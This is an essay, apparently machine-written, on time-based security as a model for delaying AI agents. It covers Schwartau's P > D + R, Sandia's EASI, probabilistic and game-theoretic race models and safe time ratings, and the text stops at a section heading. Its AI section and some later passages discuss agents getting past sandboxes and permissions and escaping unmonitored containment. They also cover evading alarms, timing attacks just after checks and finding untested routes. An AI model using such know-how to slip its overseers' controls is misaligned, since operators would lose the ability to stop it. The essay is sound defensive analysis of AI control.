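# Time-based security and time-rated barriers as models for delaying capable AI agents

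## What a delaying barrier is for

Time-based security is the principle that a defence must hold an attacker for longer than the defender takes to notice and stop the attack. A wall, a lock or a piece of software can meet that standard without being unbreakable. Safe makers and insurers already used this principle when Winn Schwartau, a security consultant, applied it to computer networks in the 1990s. It is also relevant to the newer problem of restricting what an AI system can reach when nobody can guarantee that the restriction will hold permanently.

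### The jewellery shop

The standard example is a jeweller's window. In Schwartau's account, the plate glass is there for show, and thieves can break through it with one blow of a hammer. The break sets off an alarm within about a second. The alarm takes 20 seconds to dial the police, who spend another 20 checking that the call looks genuine and 20 more sending a car. The drive takes one to four minutes. The police therefore arrive about two to five minutes after the glass breaks, so careful robbers allow themselves two minutes for the whole job.

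The basic terms all come out of this example:

- Protection time, P, is how long a barrier holds a given attacker, from the start of the attack to the attacker's goal. For the window, P is zero.
- Detection time, D, is the time from the start of an attack until the defender knows of it. Here D is one second.
- Reaction time, R, is the time from detection until the attack stops. Here R is 120 seconds. (Schwartau lets the arrival of the police car stand for the end of the robbery, which is generous to the police.)

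An arrangement is secure, on Schwartau's test, if

P > D + R

or in words, if the barrier holds for longer than detection and reaction take together. The shop fails, since zero is not more than 121 seconds. The words "a given attacker" in the definition of P matter a good deal. Toughened glass might hold off a man with a hammer for ten minutes and a man with a lorry for no time at all, so P never belongs to the glass alone. (Later writers replaced the fixed numbers with probabilities, but the logic is the same.)

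When the barrier gives no protection, D + R is the exposure time, which is how long an intruder can work unhindered. For the shop it is 121 seconds. The owner can now work out how much a thief could carry off in two minutes and take that answer to an accountant or an insurer. Schwartau sets P to zero whenever nobody has measured it, so exposure time is a worst case.

Schwartau does the same calculation for a company network. Suppose its intrusion detection system recognises every known attack within ten seconds. It then takes two minutes to notify someone, five for that person to get somewhere they can act, and two to fix the problem. Exposure time is 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and all but ten seconds of it is reaction. The figures are illustrative, and Schwartau admits that he chose five minutes to avoid embarrassing his audiences. He adds that notification alone can take as long as 64 hours,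 which is the time from 5 p.m. on a Friday to 9 a.m. on a Monday. He concludes that reaction is the neglected part of security, and that a company that starts by shopping for a stronger firewall (a filter between its network and the outside) is starting in the wrong place.

### Against the fortress

Schwartau wanted to replace what he calls the "fortress mentality", the belief that high enough walls will keep attackers out. He argues partly from military history, citing the Great Wall of China, the Berlin Wall, the Maginot Line and Troy. This is the weakest part of his case, because he counts a seven-year siege among the failures of walls, yet by his own measure a wall that holds for seven years has a very large P. The besieged had no R, because nobody came who could lift the siege. The castle image has also been used to argue for walls. Performance Computing's *The Castle Defense* (1999)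 recommends firewalls with an argument that is already about delay, that many castles began as plain stockades, which gave their builders time to build something better.

The case from software is stronger. Networks change constantly, and their administrators do not know every way in. New flaws appear daily, and patches take time to install and do not always work. People install good products wrongly, or switch off controls for maintenance and forget to switch them back on. Administrators therefore cannot say how long the barrier would hold, or whether it would hold at all. Schwartau grants that one perfect barrier exists, the air gap, meaning a computer with no connection to any network, but it is of no use to a business that bought a network to exchange data with other people.

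Schwartau's time-based security model came out of conversations with Bob Ayers, formerly of the US Defense Information Systems Agency, according to AbeBooks' *Time Based Security in a Nutshell*. Schwartau (2000) wrote in Times Higher Education that the two men worked out the model on bar napkins in Warsaw while waiting for Polish hosts who were five hours late. The year is uncertain, since Schwartau gives 1996 in *Winn Rants*, but his slides for the conference Hack in Paris (2015) date the original model to 1994. The public record starts in 1998, when the programme of the security conference Black Hat (1998) listed his talk on the model. He gave the talk again at the hacker convention DEF CON on 1 August (Schwartau, 1998, *Introducing the Time Based Security model and applying military strategies*) and published a journal version the same year (Schwartau, 1998, *Time-based security explained*).

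The book *Time Based Security* followed in 1999. Buresund gave it ten out of ten in a short review within a catalogue entry, also titled *Time Based Security*. An unsigned review, *book review.time based security*, praised the concept and recommended the book to managers, but found no grounded method for applying it in a real network. That criticism also fairly applies to the formula P > D + R, which specifies what a defender should compare but not how to obtain the value of P.

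### Why safes

Testing establishes how long a safe can resist attack. A vault buyer, for example, can find out how long a torch of a given heat takes to burn through the wall. Schwartau complained that firewall buyers have no comparable measurement. "You can't measure a firewall," he told a panel in Toronto, according to IT World Canada. He said that even if the manufacturer ships a perfect product, the customer can remove its protection by pressing one wrong button.

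The other two terms, D and R, are easier to measure. In *Measure Your Security*, Schwartau describes a test for D in which a tester plants code that the detector should catch, starts a stopwatch, and stops it when the detector reports something. R is timed from the alarm to the completed repair. Schwartau wants both times to include the human steps. A defender can therefore know D and R fairly well while having no idea of P, so Schwartau concentrates on shortening D and R.

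Others wanted to measure P directly. In *Cyberspace Underwriters Laboratories*, Tan (1999), of the hacker group L0pht, proposed rating security products the way Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, rates safes. Its labels, such as TL-15 and TL-30, state how many minutes a safe withstands skilled safe-crackers with a stated set of tools. Customers would learn from such a rating what a product resists and for how long, whereas a plain certificate encourages them to believe that the product is "secure". But Tan thought a rating in minutes would not mean much for a computer until detection improved. A burglar has to finish before staff return and find the broken safe, while an unnoticed hacker can take as long as he likes and usually copies things, so nothing is missing afterwards.

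In *CRYPTO-GRAM, January 15, 2001*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2001) gave seven reasons why he thought the plan was a bad one. Safe-cracking tools hardly change, but a couple of dozen new flaws were found in major software every week, so any rating would be out of date within months. Testing one large program would cost millions without guaranteeing that it was secure, and an update would mean testing it again. A safe is as hard to crack in a house as in a bank, but the security of a network product depends on what surrounds it and how its user sets it up. Owners may never learn of a break-in. Schneier also worried about who could afford an evaluation and whether any rating body would be willing to fail a Microsoft product.

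The last reason is the most serious because it concerns the unit of measurement. Schneier argues that computer attacks do not take time in the way that safe-cracking does, because a product either has a usable flaw or does not. One explanation is that a burglar does most of the work at the safe, with the alarm switched on, while a computer intruder can look for a flaw weeks ahead on another copy of the same product, when no defender's clock is running. The slow part is then over before the attack starts in the sense that P requires.

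Schwartau, Tan and Schneier agreed that nobody knew the protection time, P, of a piece of software. Schwartau would call it zero, Tan would test it, and Schneier doubted that it could sensibly be given in minutes. Their disagreement matters again when the barrier is meant to hold back an AI system.

### Restricting an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. To repair a faulty program, for example, it opens files, runs the program, reads the error messages, changes some code and tries again, perhaps for hours and often without a person approving each step. The agent needs access to do this, and its operator can limit that access in several ways. Permissions determine which files, accounts and commands the agent may use, and which actions require a human's approval. An isolated environment, often called a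 sandbox, is a real or simulated computer that is supposed to have no route to the operator's other machines. Network limits cut the agent off from the internet or let it reach only a short list of addresses.

Each of these is a barrier, and any attempt to get past it counts as an attack, whatever the reason. An agent may go around a restriction because a user told it to, or because the forbidden route is the quickest way to finish a harmless task. Outsiders also use agents to try to get in, and the inequality applies to agents on either side of the barrier.

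A barrier may be worth having even if it is expected to fail eventually. ClearOPS's *A richer understanding of what's already understood*, a practitioner's appreciation of Schwartau's book, assumes that all security systems fail and that the only question is when. If a sandbox holds an agent for an hour, the operator has an hour for a monitoring program to flag something odd, a person to read the record, and somebody to shut the agent down. Without the sandbox, they would find out what the agent had done only afterwards.

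The barrier may also shorten D. An agent that has to work at a barrier tends to leave failed attempts, which look more like an attack than the traces of an agent that can go anywhere. In the same way, the jeweller's window gives no protection but makes a noise when it breaks. Total isolation, like Schwartau's air gap, is stricter, but an agent with access to nothing can do very little work, so an operator who wants the work done has to accept a barrier with some openings.

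A delaying barrier doesn't help if nobody is monitoring it. The detection time D then has no upper limit, so no finite protection time P is long enough. Whether an agent escapes an unmonitored sandbox depends only on how long it keeps trying.

The hard case is an agent that is superhumanly capable, meaning better than the best human teams at a particular attack. An agent could be superhuman at finding software flaws but ordinary at talking an administrator into handing over a password. Being better is also different from being faster. Suppose the best human testers need 30 minutes to get through a barrier. An agent that uses their methods ten times as fast needs three minutes, and a defender who knows that factor can divide the rating by it. But an agent that finds a method none of the testers thought of might need three minutes or three seconds, and the defender cannot calculate the time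 from the rating because the testers never timed that method.

Even against human thieves the inequality takes a good deal for granted. The jeweller gets the rings back if the police catch the robbers on the pavement. A company whose files an intruder has copied gets nothing back by throwing the intruder out, and Schwartau himself told the Toronto panel that a clever one will have planted a hidden program and erased the tracks before anybody arrives. A defender who relies on P > D + R against a capable agent is making six assumptions:

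- The defender knows the methods of attack, so that whoever estimated P had considered the one that the attacker uses.
- The alarm sounds early, while enough of P is left for a response.
- The attacker cannot reach the alarm, whether to silence it, delay it or feed it false information.
- The response comes and suffices, which means that somebody acts on the alarm and has the means to stop this attacker.
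- The attacker's numbers and tools are bounded, and stay within what the estimate of P allowed for.
- Stopping the attack undoes the loss, or at least limits it.

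## The mathematics of delay, detection and response

Schwartau's test, P > D + R, compares three fixed numbers, but in practice all three vary. The same burglar is slower on some nights than on others, a guard may be at the far end of the site when the alarm sounds, and a sensor that usually notices intruders will sometimes miss one. A defender therefore has to ask how likely the defence is to win, instead of calling an arrangement secure or insecure. The condition for winning is still the same inequality, which can be rearranged as P − D > R. This means that when the alarm sounds, the intruder must still need more time than the response takes.

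### Probability of interruption

Security analysts assigned probabilities to the outcome of this race about two decades before Schwartau's book. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, presented the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, a method from Sandia Laboratories, an American government laboratory, for assessing guarded sites. The method produces a single number, the probability of interruption. A later record, Sandia National Labs' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, defines this as the probability that the response force arrives before the intruders complete their task. The calculation is simple enough for a pocket calculator, and Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, gave the programs, along with the mathematics and examples from nuclear sites.

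An alarm requires a sensor to detect the intruder and a message to reach the response force, so

Pr(alarm) = Pr(detection) × Pr(communication)

For a site with one sensor,

Pr(interruption) = Pr(alarm) × Pr(response arrives in time, given the alarm)

The last factor is where P − D > R comes in. EASI divides the intruder's route into tasks, such as getting through a fence or crossing a yard, and gives each task an average time and a standard deviation (a measure of how much the time varies). Adding up the tasks still ahead when the sensor fires gives the time left. Bennett and Sasser assume that the time left and the response time are independent of each other, and that both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Let μ be the average time left minus the average response time, and let σ be the standard deviation of that difference, whose square is the sum of the two variances. The response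 arrives in time if the difference turns out positive. The calculator programs approximate the chance of this by

q = e^(1.7μ/σ) / (1 + e^(1.7μ/σ))

If the intruder and the guards need the same time on average, μ is zero and q is one half. A difference of a few seconds between their average times pushes q close to 0 or 1 when σ is small, but changes it little when σ is large.

With several sensors, the second one matters only if the first raised no alarm, the third only if the first two raised none, and so on. Write A₁, A₂, A₃ for the chances that each sensor produces an alarm, and q₁, q₂, q₃ for the chances that a response to each alarm arrives in time. Then

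Pr(interruption) = A₁q₁ + (1 − A₁)A₂q₂ + (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)A₃q₃ + …

In Bennett and Sasser's first example, a saboteur gets through a fence, crosses open ground under a camera, and breaks through two locked doors to reach a vital component. Guards need four minutes on average to respond, and an alarm reaches them nine times in ten.

| Sensor | Chance of detection | Average time left when it fires | Chance that the response arrives in time |
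|---|---|---|---|
| Camera on the open ground | 0.30 | 7.6 minutes | almost 1 |
| Outer door | 0.97 | 3.6 minutes | 0.13 |
| Inner door | 0.97 | 0.1 minutes | almost 0 |

The camera contributes 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The outer door adds about 0.08 and the inner door nothing, for a total of 0.35. The site therefore stops this saboteur about one time in three, even though two of its sensors almost never miss, because both fire too late. Raising the camera's chance of detection from 0.3 to 0.8 lifts the total to 0.75. Keeping the original camera but halving the response time to two minutes lifts it to 0.91, because the outer door's alarm then comes in time.

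That last figure is higher than 0.9, the chance that an alarm gets through, which is a weakness in the formula. This can happen only because the formula treats communication failures as independent, so that losing the camera's message does not make losing the door's message more likely. If the cause is a dead radio, every alarm fails together and the probability of interruption cannot exceed 0.9. In this example it would be about 0.88. The gap is small here, but it would be much larger with an intruder who tries to cut the line.

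Bennett said from the start that the method's usefulness depends on whether the analyst can identify the sequences of action that matter and get data that reflect them. EASI also models events only until the guards arrive. Bennett and Sasser assume a force large enough at least to hold up the intruders until more help comes, and leave others to work out the size needed. Later Sandia teaching material multiplies the probability of interruption by a probability of neutralisation, the chance that the guards then overcome the intruders.

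### The critical detection point

The International Training Course's *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model*, notes for a 2007 course in Albuquerque on protecting nuclear sites, uses a simplified version of EASI. This version uses average times and one planned response time, which the guards should be able to meet reliably, so each alarm is either in time or too late. The critical detection point is the last point on an intruder's path at which an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to respond.

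Suppose a site has four barriers and a response that takes 150 seconds. Each barrier has a sensor that can detect an intruder starting work on that barrier.

| Barrier | Time to get through | Time left at its start | Chance of detection | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 s | 300 s | 0.2 | yes |
| 2 | 60 s | 270 s | 0.3 | yes |
| 3 | 120 s | 210 s | 0.5 | yes |
| 4 | 90 s | 90 s | 0.9 | no |

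The critical detection point is the start of the third barrier. The intruder evades the first three sensors with probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28, so the probability of timely detection is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72. If the response always takes 150 seconds, this is also the probability of interruption. Counting all four sensors would give 0.97, which is the probability of detecting the intruder at any point, even too late to interrupt the intrusion.

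The position of the sensor at each barrier also matters. Delay counts only after the alarm has sounded, so a wall's delay counts only if the sensor is in front of it. The course's examples assume that detection happens at the end of each delay, once the intruder is through the fence or door. On that assumption, the third sensor in the table would fire with 90 seconds left, and the result would fall from 0.72 to 0.44.

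An intruder who knows the layout should therefore follow the strategy in the course notes, which is to minimise detection before the critical detection point and minimise delay after it. The intruder can move slowly at first because the response doesn't start until someone notices. After the critical detection point, an alarm can no longer bring help in time, so the intruder no longer needs to be quiet.

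Now let the intruder work faster while the sensors and the guards stay as they are.

| Intruder's speed | Time left at the four sensors | Sensors in time | Probability of interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 300, 270, 210, 90 s | 3 | 0.72 |
| 1.5 times | 200, 180, 140, 60 s | 2 | 0.44 |
| 1.9 times | 158, 142, 111, 47 s | 1 | 0.20 |
| 10 times | 30, 27, 21, 9 s | 0 | 0 |

The probability falls in steps and reaches zero once the intruder is twice as fast. At ten times the speed, every alarm comes too late, so even perfect sensors would not help. Only a longer delay or a faster response would raise the probability, and restoring it to 0.72 without adding delay requires a response in under 21 seconds.

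The course notes contain the same kind of drop. In their example of an attack on a pump, the probability of interruption is 0.89 if the guards take 100 seconds to respond and 0.64 if they take 120, because with the extra 20 seconds one more alarm comes too late to help. The notes then cut the response time to 40 seconds, raise the probability of detection at the outer door from 0.6 to 0.9, and lengthen the time needed to wreck the pump from 20 to 50 seconds. Together, these changes bring the probability of interruption to 0.997. The longer task helps because the sensor on the last door now fires with 50 seconds left instead of 20.

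The analysis so far covers one route, but an intruder may choose another. The course therefore has analysts draw a site as a series of layers, list the ways through each, and rate the whole site by the route with the lowest probability of interruption, assuming the intruder can find it. The sample site in the notes has two ways through the outermost layer, three through each of the next two and two through each of the two after that, which makes 72 ways in. A thief also has to get out, and any exit can follow any entry, so there are 72 squared, or 5,184, routes for theft. A computer can search every route on the diagram, but a route that nobody drew doesn't affect the rating, even if its probability of interruption is zero.

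### A race between random clocks

EASI suits intruders whose tasks take fairly predictable times. In Bennett and Sasser's example, getting through a locked door takes three minutes, with a standard deviation of 18 seconds. A search for a software flaw is less predictable and may succeed in the first second or run for a week. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance*, a September 2026 preprint from the company Bud Ecosystem, models the race between attacker and defender when times vary in this way. The paper is not peer reviewed, and its rates are illustrative, not measured.

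The paper writes T_H for the time until harm, T_D for the time until usable detection, and M for the time from detection to effective mitigation. These correspond to P, D and R, and the defender prevents the harm if

T_D + M < T_H

Suppose harm has the same chance of occurring in every second, however long the attack has already lasted. The time until harm then follows an exponential distribution with rate α and mean 1/α, and the chance that no harm has occurred by time t is e^(−αt). Assume also that the time until detection follows an exponential distribution with rate γ, independent of the time until harm, and that mitigation always takes m seconds.

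The probability of prevention follows in three steps. The probability density of detection at time t is γe^(−γt). If detection happens at t, mitigation finishes at t + m, and the chance that no harm has occurred by then is e^(−α(t + m)). Multiplying the two and adding up over all possible values of t gives

P(prevent) = ∫₀^∞ γe^(−γt) e^(−α(t + m)) dt = γ/(α + γ) · e^(−αm)

The factor γ/(α + γ) is the chance that the defender notices before the harm occurs, and e^(−αm) is the chance that, once the defender has noticed, the harm does not occur during the m seconds that mitigation takes.

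The paper's example sets α at 0.02 per second and γ at 0.10 per second, so harm takes 50 seconds on average and detection takes 10. The chance of prevention is 0.10/0.12 = 0.833 with no mitigation delay and falls to 0.457 with a delay of 30 seconds.

Schwartau's inequality can mislead when its terms are averages. In this example P is 50 seconds on average, D is 10 and R is 30, so P > D + R holds with ten seconds to spare, yet the defence fails more often than it succeeds because many attacks finish early. A barrier that held for exactly 50 seconds every time would have the same average but a dependable minimum, which would make it far better. The defender would then only need to detect the attack within the first 20 seconds, and the chance of that is 0.865.

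Now make the attacker ten times as fast by raising α to 0.20.

| Harm rate α (per second) | Mitigation delay m | Prevention with γ = 0.10 | Prevention with instant detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | none | 0.833 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 30 s | 0.457 | 0.549 |
| 0.20 | none | 0.333 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 30 s | 0.0008 | 0.0025 |

The last column gives the limit for perfect detection. As γ grows without bound, γ/(α + γ) approaches 1, leaving e^(−αm). A defender with a flawless, instantaneous alarm and a 30-second response would still stop the slower attacker only 55% of the time, and the faster one about once in 400 attempts. Better monitoring would therefore add at most nine percentage points in the first case and practically nothing in the second.

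The formula depends only on the ratio γ/α and the product αm, so a defender who wants to get back to 0.457 against the tenfold attacker must detect ten times as fast and cut mitigation from 30 seconds to 3. If ten attackers work independently at the old rate and the defender loses as soon as one succeeds, their combined rate is 10α, the same as that of one attacker ten times as fast. Ten attackers may also be ten times as easy to notice, but with a 30-second mitigation delay that would only raise the chance of prevention to 0.002.

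If the mitigation time M is random and independent of the other two clocks, the average of e^(−αM) replaces e^(−αm). For the same average response time, this variation helps the defender a little. An exponentially distributed response time with a mean of 30 seconds gives 0.52, compared with 0.457 for a fixed 30 seconds, because very quick responses raise the average of e^(−αM) more than very slow ones lower it. The formula also assumes that mitigation always works once complete and does no harm. The paper notes that a partial or failed intervention would need a larger model.

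Independence is the most worrying assumption. Without it the formula fails, and the defender needs the probability that harm comes later than T_D + M *given* the values of T_D and M. A small example shows how much the result can depend on this assumption. Suppose half of all attacks take 100 seconds and half take 20, detection takes 5 seconds half the time and 50 seconds the other half, and mitigation always takes 10 seconds.

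- If the clocks are independent, the defender loses only when a fast attack meets slow detection, and so wins 75% of the time.
- If the fast attacks are also the quiet ones, every fast attack meets slow detection, and the defender wins 50% of the time.
- If the fast attacks are the noisy ones, the defender always wins.

The separate records of attack times and detection times would be identical in all three cases. A defender who measured both carefully, but never checked which values occurred together, could not tell a defence that stops half of attacks from one that stops them all. Capable attackers make the bad case more likely, because they can use the same skill to shorten an attack and to hide it.

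The race also leaves out strategy, because both clocks start at an agreed moment and run at given rates. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* says that favourable odds in such a race are not an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither side could do better by changing its own plan. To establish an equilibrium, a model has to specify what each side can do, knows and wants.

### When the attacker chooses the moment

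Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, built a game-theoretic model from Schwartau's three terms after finding too little incident data to settle the question empirically. The model belongs to a family of games that began with FlipIt, in which two players make costly moves to compete for control of a resource and neither can see who currently controls it.

A defender and an attacker compete for control of a computer system over an unlimited period. The attacker launches an attack every t_A units of time, at a cost of c_A each. The defender checks the system every t_D units, at a cost of c_k each, and resets it to a safe state whenever a check finds an intrusion, at a further cost of c_D. Each player's first move comes at a random point within that player's own interval, so neither knows exactly when the other will act. An attack takes a constant time p to succeed,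 detecting an intrusion takes a constant time d, and a reset takes a constant time r. An attack launched during detection or reset fails because it targets a system that is about to change.

The game is harder for the defender than anything in Schwartau, because the defender can detect an attack only after it has succeeded. The condition P > D + R can therefore never hold, and the players compete over how long the attacker stays in control after each successful attack.

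Let τ be the share of time in which the defender controls the system, and δ the average time between resets. The payoffs are

defender: τ − c_D/δ − c_k/t_D

attacker: (1 − τ) − c_A/t_A

Each side receives its share of control, less what it spends per unit of time. Farhang and Grossklags work out τ for six ranges of t_D relative to t_A, and the two extremes give the main result. When the defender checks often, with t_D no greater than t_A − p − d − r,

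τ = 1 − (t_D/2 + d + r)/t_A

Protection time has dropped out. A stronger barrier makes the attacker's control begin later, but once it begins it lasts just as long. The defender takes half a checking interval on average to get round to looking, then d to find the intrusion and r to remove it. When checks are rare, with t_D at least t_A + p + d + r, the result reverses:

τ = (t_A/2 + p)/t_D

Here the result does not depend on the detection or reaction time. After each reset, the defender keeps control until the next attack begins, t_A/2 later on average, and then for the time p that the attack needs. A quicker reset starts this period earlier but does not lengthen it. In the four ranges between these extremes, all three times affect the result.

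If p = 3, d = 10 and r = 1, with an attack every 200 time units and a check every 45, the defender controls the system about 83% of the time. Increasing p tenfold, to 30, does not change that figure, while cutting d from 10 to 1 raises it to 88%. With the original values of p, d and r, but an attack every 20 units and a check every 100, the defender's share is 13%. Cutting d does not change this share, and doubling p raises it to 16%.

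Schwartau's advice to work on detection and reaction is therefore right only for a defender who checks often. His own reason was that nobody had measured P, but in the game p may be irrelevant even though everybody knows it. This result depends on the game's rule that there is no alarm before the attack succeeds. In EASI, a longer delay after the alarm gives the guards more time.

The model also gives a rule for how often to check. Against an attacker who moves slowly, and with checks neither too cheap nor too dear, the defender's best interval is

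t_D = √(2c_k t_A)

which does not depend on p, d or r. The interval of 45 in the example comes from this formula with a checking cost of 5. Because of the square root, a defender who faces attacks four times as often should check only twice as often, as long as attacks stay infrequent enough for the formula to apply.

For p = 3, d = 10, r = 1, c_k = 5, c_D = 10 and c_A = 0.5, Farhang and Grossklags report an equilibrium with an attack every 14.9 time units and a check every 28.9. By the formula for rare checks, the defender then controls the system only 36% of the time. This equilibrium looks doubtful. Farhang and Grossklags acknowledge that the players' best-response curves cross where the attacker's best choice jumps from one value to another. The paper's formulas also put the defender's payoff there at about −0.16, whereas a defender who never checked would lose the system entirely but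 have no costs, for a payoff of zero. Unless something outside the model obliges the defender to check, never checking is the better choice. These doubts don't affect the formulas for τ, which come from counting time and hold whether or not the players choose well.

The game extends the race by letting both sides adjust. An attacker who faces frequent checks may attack less often, and a defender will let intrusions run if checks take too many resources. But the attacker in the model chooses only how often to attack. The random starting points hide the exact time of the next check, which helps the defender considerably. An attacker who learned the schedule would time each attack to succeed just after a check and keep control for a whole checking interval instead of half of one. In the example with an attack every 200 units, the defender's share would fall from 83% to 72%, with p, d and r unchanged.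 Checking at irregular times would be the natural answer, but Farhang and Grossklags leave non-fixed schedules for later work.

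## How safes and other barriers get their time ratings

The timing models all require a figure for how long the barrier holds, and safes are among the few barriers labeled with one. Such a safe is a time-rated barrier, meaning a testing body has certified it to resist a stated kind of attack for a stated time. The rating applies only to the tools, the faces of the safe and the definition of entry that the testers used.

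### A TL-15 and a TL-30 test

In the United States, the ratings come from UL 687, the Underwriters Laboratories *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (ULSE, 2005). Its scope lists ten classes, nine of which have a number of minutes in their names. The simplest is TL-15, for a tool-resistant safe that holds for 15 minutes when testers attack its door and front face.

Two testers carry out the attack. According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, they may use chisels, punches, screwdrivers, hammers up to 8 pounds, pry bars up to 5 feet long, picking tools, portable drills with bits up to half an inch, grinding points and devices that apply pressure. They succeed if they open the door or make a hole of at least 6 square inches. A round hole that size is just over 2¾ inches across, which most people would struggle to get a hand through. If the testers have done neither after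 15 minutes of net working time, the safe passes.

According to Safe and Vault Store, a dealer, the testers are engineers who have the manufacturer's blueprints and can take the safe apart beforehand to see how it works. The 15 minutes therefore don't include the time they spend studying the design.

A TL-30 test runs for 30 minutes and allows more tools than a TL-15 test. The *AmVault TL 15 TL 30 High Security Safe Catalog*, from the manufacturer AmSec, lists the additional tools as abrasive cutting wheels and power saws, and describes the resulting protection as "moderate". The extra tools make the two labels harder to compare than their numbers suggest. A TL-15 safe has not been tested against a power saw, so its label doesn't indicate how long it would resist one.

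A safe must also meet construction rules. Dean Safe's *truth about tl ratings commercial security safes*, another dealer's page, lists a minimum weight of 750 pounds or secure anchor points. This requirement is presumably meant to stop burglars from carrying the safe to a place with no alarm, where they could take as long as they needed to open it.

### More tools, more faces

In other classes, the letters TR add cutting torches to the test, TX adds explosives as well, and X6 extends the attack from the door and front face to the whole body.

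| Class | Means of attack | Faces attacked | Net working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | Tools | Door and front | 15 minutes |
| TL-30 | Tools, including saws and cutting wheels | Door and front | 30 minutes |
| TRTL-30 | Tools and torches | Door and front | 30 minutes |
| TL-15X6, TL-30X6 | Tools | Door and body | 15 or 30 minutes |
| TRTL-15X6, TRTL-30X6, TRTL-60X6 | Tools and torches | Door and body | 15, 30 or 60 minutes |
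| TXTL-60X6 | Tools, torches and explosives | Door and body | 60 minutes |

In an X6 test, each of the safe's six faces has to hold separately for the full time, as Safe and Vault Store explains for the TL-30X6. Liberty Safe's *Home & Gun Safe Ratings* lists the faces as the door, back, bottom, top and sides.

Testers may therefore never have attacked the back of an ordinary TL-30 safe. This may be reasonable for a safe set in a concrete wall, where a burglar can reach only the door, but if the same safe stands in the middle of a stockroom, the label doesn't give its protection time. The back is then an untested route, like the one in Sandia's path analysis.

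### Why 30 minutes is more than 30 minutes

Net working time includes only the time testers spend attacking the safe. As Safe and Vault Store puts it, "when the tool comes off the safe, the clock stops".

The European test measures time in a similar way, with more explicit written rules. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the 2012 text of EN 1143-1, the European standard for safes and strongrooms. The testers have their tools ready for immediate use before they begin. The timekeeper starts the clock when a tool touches the safe and stops it when contact ends. Time spent moving a drill stand, clearing debris, inspecting the damage or waiting for smoke to disperse doesn't count. The count does include time spent freeing a stuck tool, toppling the safe to reach another side, or briefly lifting a power hammer to change its angle.

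Suppose, as an invented example, that a gang has a tool on the safe for two minutes in every five and spends the other three changing bits, clearing rubble and listening for the police. It needs 75 minutes to put in 30 minutes of net working time. The introduction to EN 1143-1 warns that real burglaries are likely to take considerably longer than tests, depending on the criminal, the conditions and the tools available. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) makes the same point about American government containers, some of which have a forced-entry rating of zero minutes but may take an hour or more to open in the field.

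The extra time helps the defender, but nobody certifies it. A better-organised gang wastes less time, and a gang that never had to put down its tools would need only the rated 30 minutes. A cautious defender should therefore use the net time as P in P > D + R.

### A tool outside the list

Blaze points out that even the net time is not a lower bound in the computer security sense of a guaranteed minimum, because a tool or technique unknown at the time of the test might get through much sooner. The rating is also a poor upper bound, since few burglars will have conditions as good as the laboratory's. Blaze treats the ratings as guidelines for comparing safes, and as approximate lower bounds only if tools and techniques stop improving, an assumption he calls perhaps tenuous.

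A safe's time rating can leave out old tools as well as new ones. The TL-30 test, for example, doesn't allow torches, so the rating is no evidence of whether a safe would resist one for five minutes or fifty. Drills and torches defeat a barrier by different physical means, and a material that blunts a drill may melt easily.

The European testers cover a wider range of tools, which they group by type, power and size, with a category for tools made specially for the job. They still work under limits that a burglar can ignore. They may not lengthen a lever, enlarge a torch nozzle, or use an electric tool and a thermal tool at the same time. The tool attack test also excludes picking the lock or working out its combination without damage, because locks have their own standard.

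New tools can shorten the time a barrier holds. For example, Blaze calculates that even a combination lock with relatively loose tolerances has about 51,200 effective combinations, too many for a person to try by hand. A commercially available machine that turns the dial automatically also tries every combination, but it works faster than a person and without breaks, so it can open most three-number locks overnight or over a weekend.

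### Resistance units

European testers don't put minutes on the label at all. They convert each attack into a score in resistance units, using the formula

V = (Σt × c) + ΣBV

Here Σt is the total operating time in minutes, c is the highest coefficient of any tool in the attack, and ΣBV is the sum of all the tools' basic values. The testers round the result up to a whole number.

The coefficient reflects noise, smoke, fumes and anything else that makes detection more likely. It ranges from 5 units a minute for small hand tools to 15 for the heaviest equipment allowed against a safe, and up to 35 for equipment allowed only against strongrooms and their doors. The basic value reflects how hard the tool is to obtain, carry and use, and how much a burglar must know to use it well. One resistance unit is officially a minute's work with a tool that has a coefficient of 1 and a basic value of 0,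 though no timed tool in the standard has a coefficient below 5.

As a worked example, take a powerful electric building hammer, with a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 25. If the testers need eight minutes to get through, the score is

V = (8 × 10) + 25 = 105

The hammer's bit adds a few units, but not enough to change the grade. Complete access means opening the door wide or making a hole that a disc 350 millimetres across could pass through. For this, grade II requires 80 units and grade III requires 120. The safe qualifies for grade II.

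Suppose the same testers try a smaller electric hammer, with a coefficient of 7.5 and a basic value of 11, and get through in 12 minutes. The score is (12 × 7.5) + 11 = 101. This attack is slower but has the lower score, and the testers are supposed to look for the lowest score, so a resistance value does not measure the fastest way in. A defender who used the 12 minutes as P would overestimate the delay by four minutes if the burglars brought the bigger hammer and were willing to make more noise.

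The same grade can mean quite different times. The table below gives the operating time at which each hammer would reach the required score, again leaving out the bits.

| Grade | Units for complete access | Larger hammer | Smaller hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 50 | 2.5 min | 5.2 min |
| II | 80 | 5.5 min | 9.2 min |
| III | 120 | 9.5 min | 14.5 min |
| V | 270 | 24.5 min | 34.5 min |
| X | 1,350 | 132.5 min | 178.5 min |

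The Malaysian edition notes that international banks and high-end jewellers generally need grade V.

A resistance unit mixes two terms of Schwartau's inequality, protection time and detection time. A minute with a noisy tool counts for more because somebody is more likely to hear it. This weighting makes sense for a shop on an occupied street, but much less for a warehouse with nobody within earshot, where noise does not shorten detection time. An analyst who wants to calculate a probability of interruption therefore has to recover the operating times from the test record.

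European tests also define entry differently. Testers score partial access separately, and it requires a hole that a disc 125 millimetres across can pass through. That hole has about three times the area of UL's six square inches, so European and American tests of the same door would stop at different points, and a table that converts European grades into TL classes can only be approximate.

### Separate times for a break-in that nobody notices

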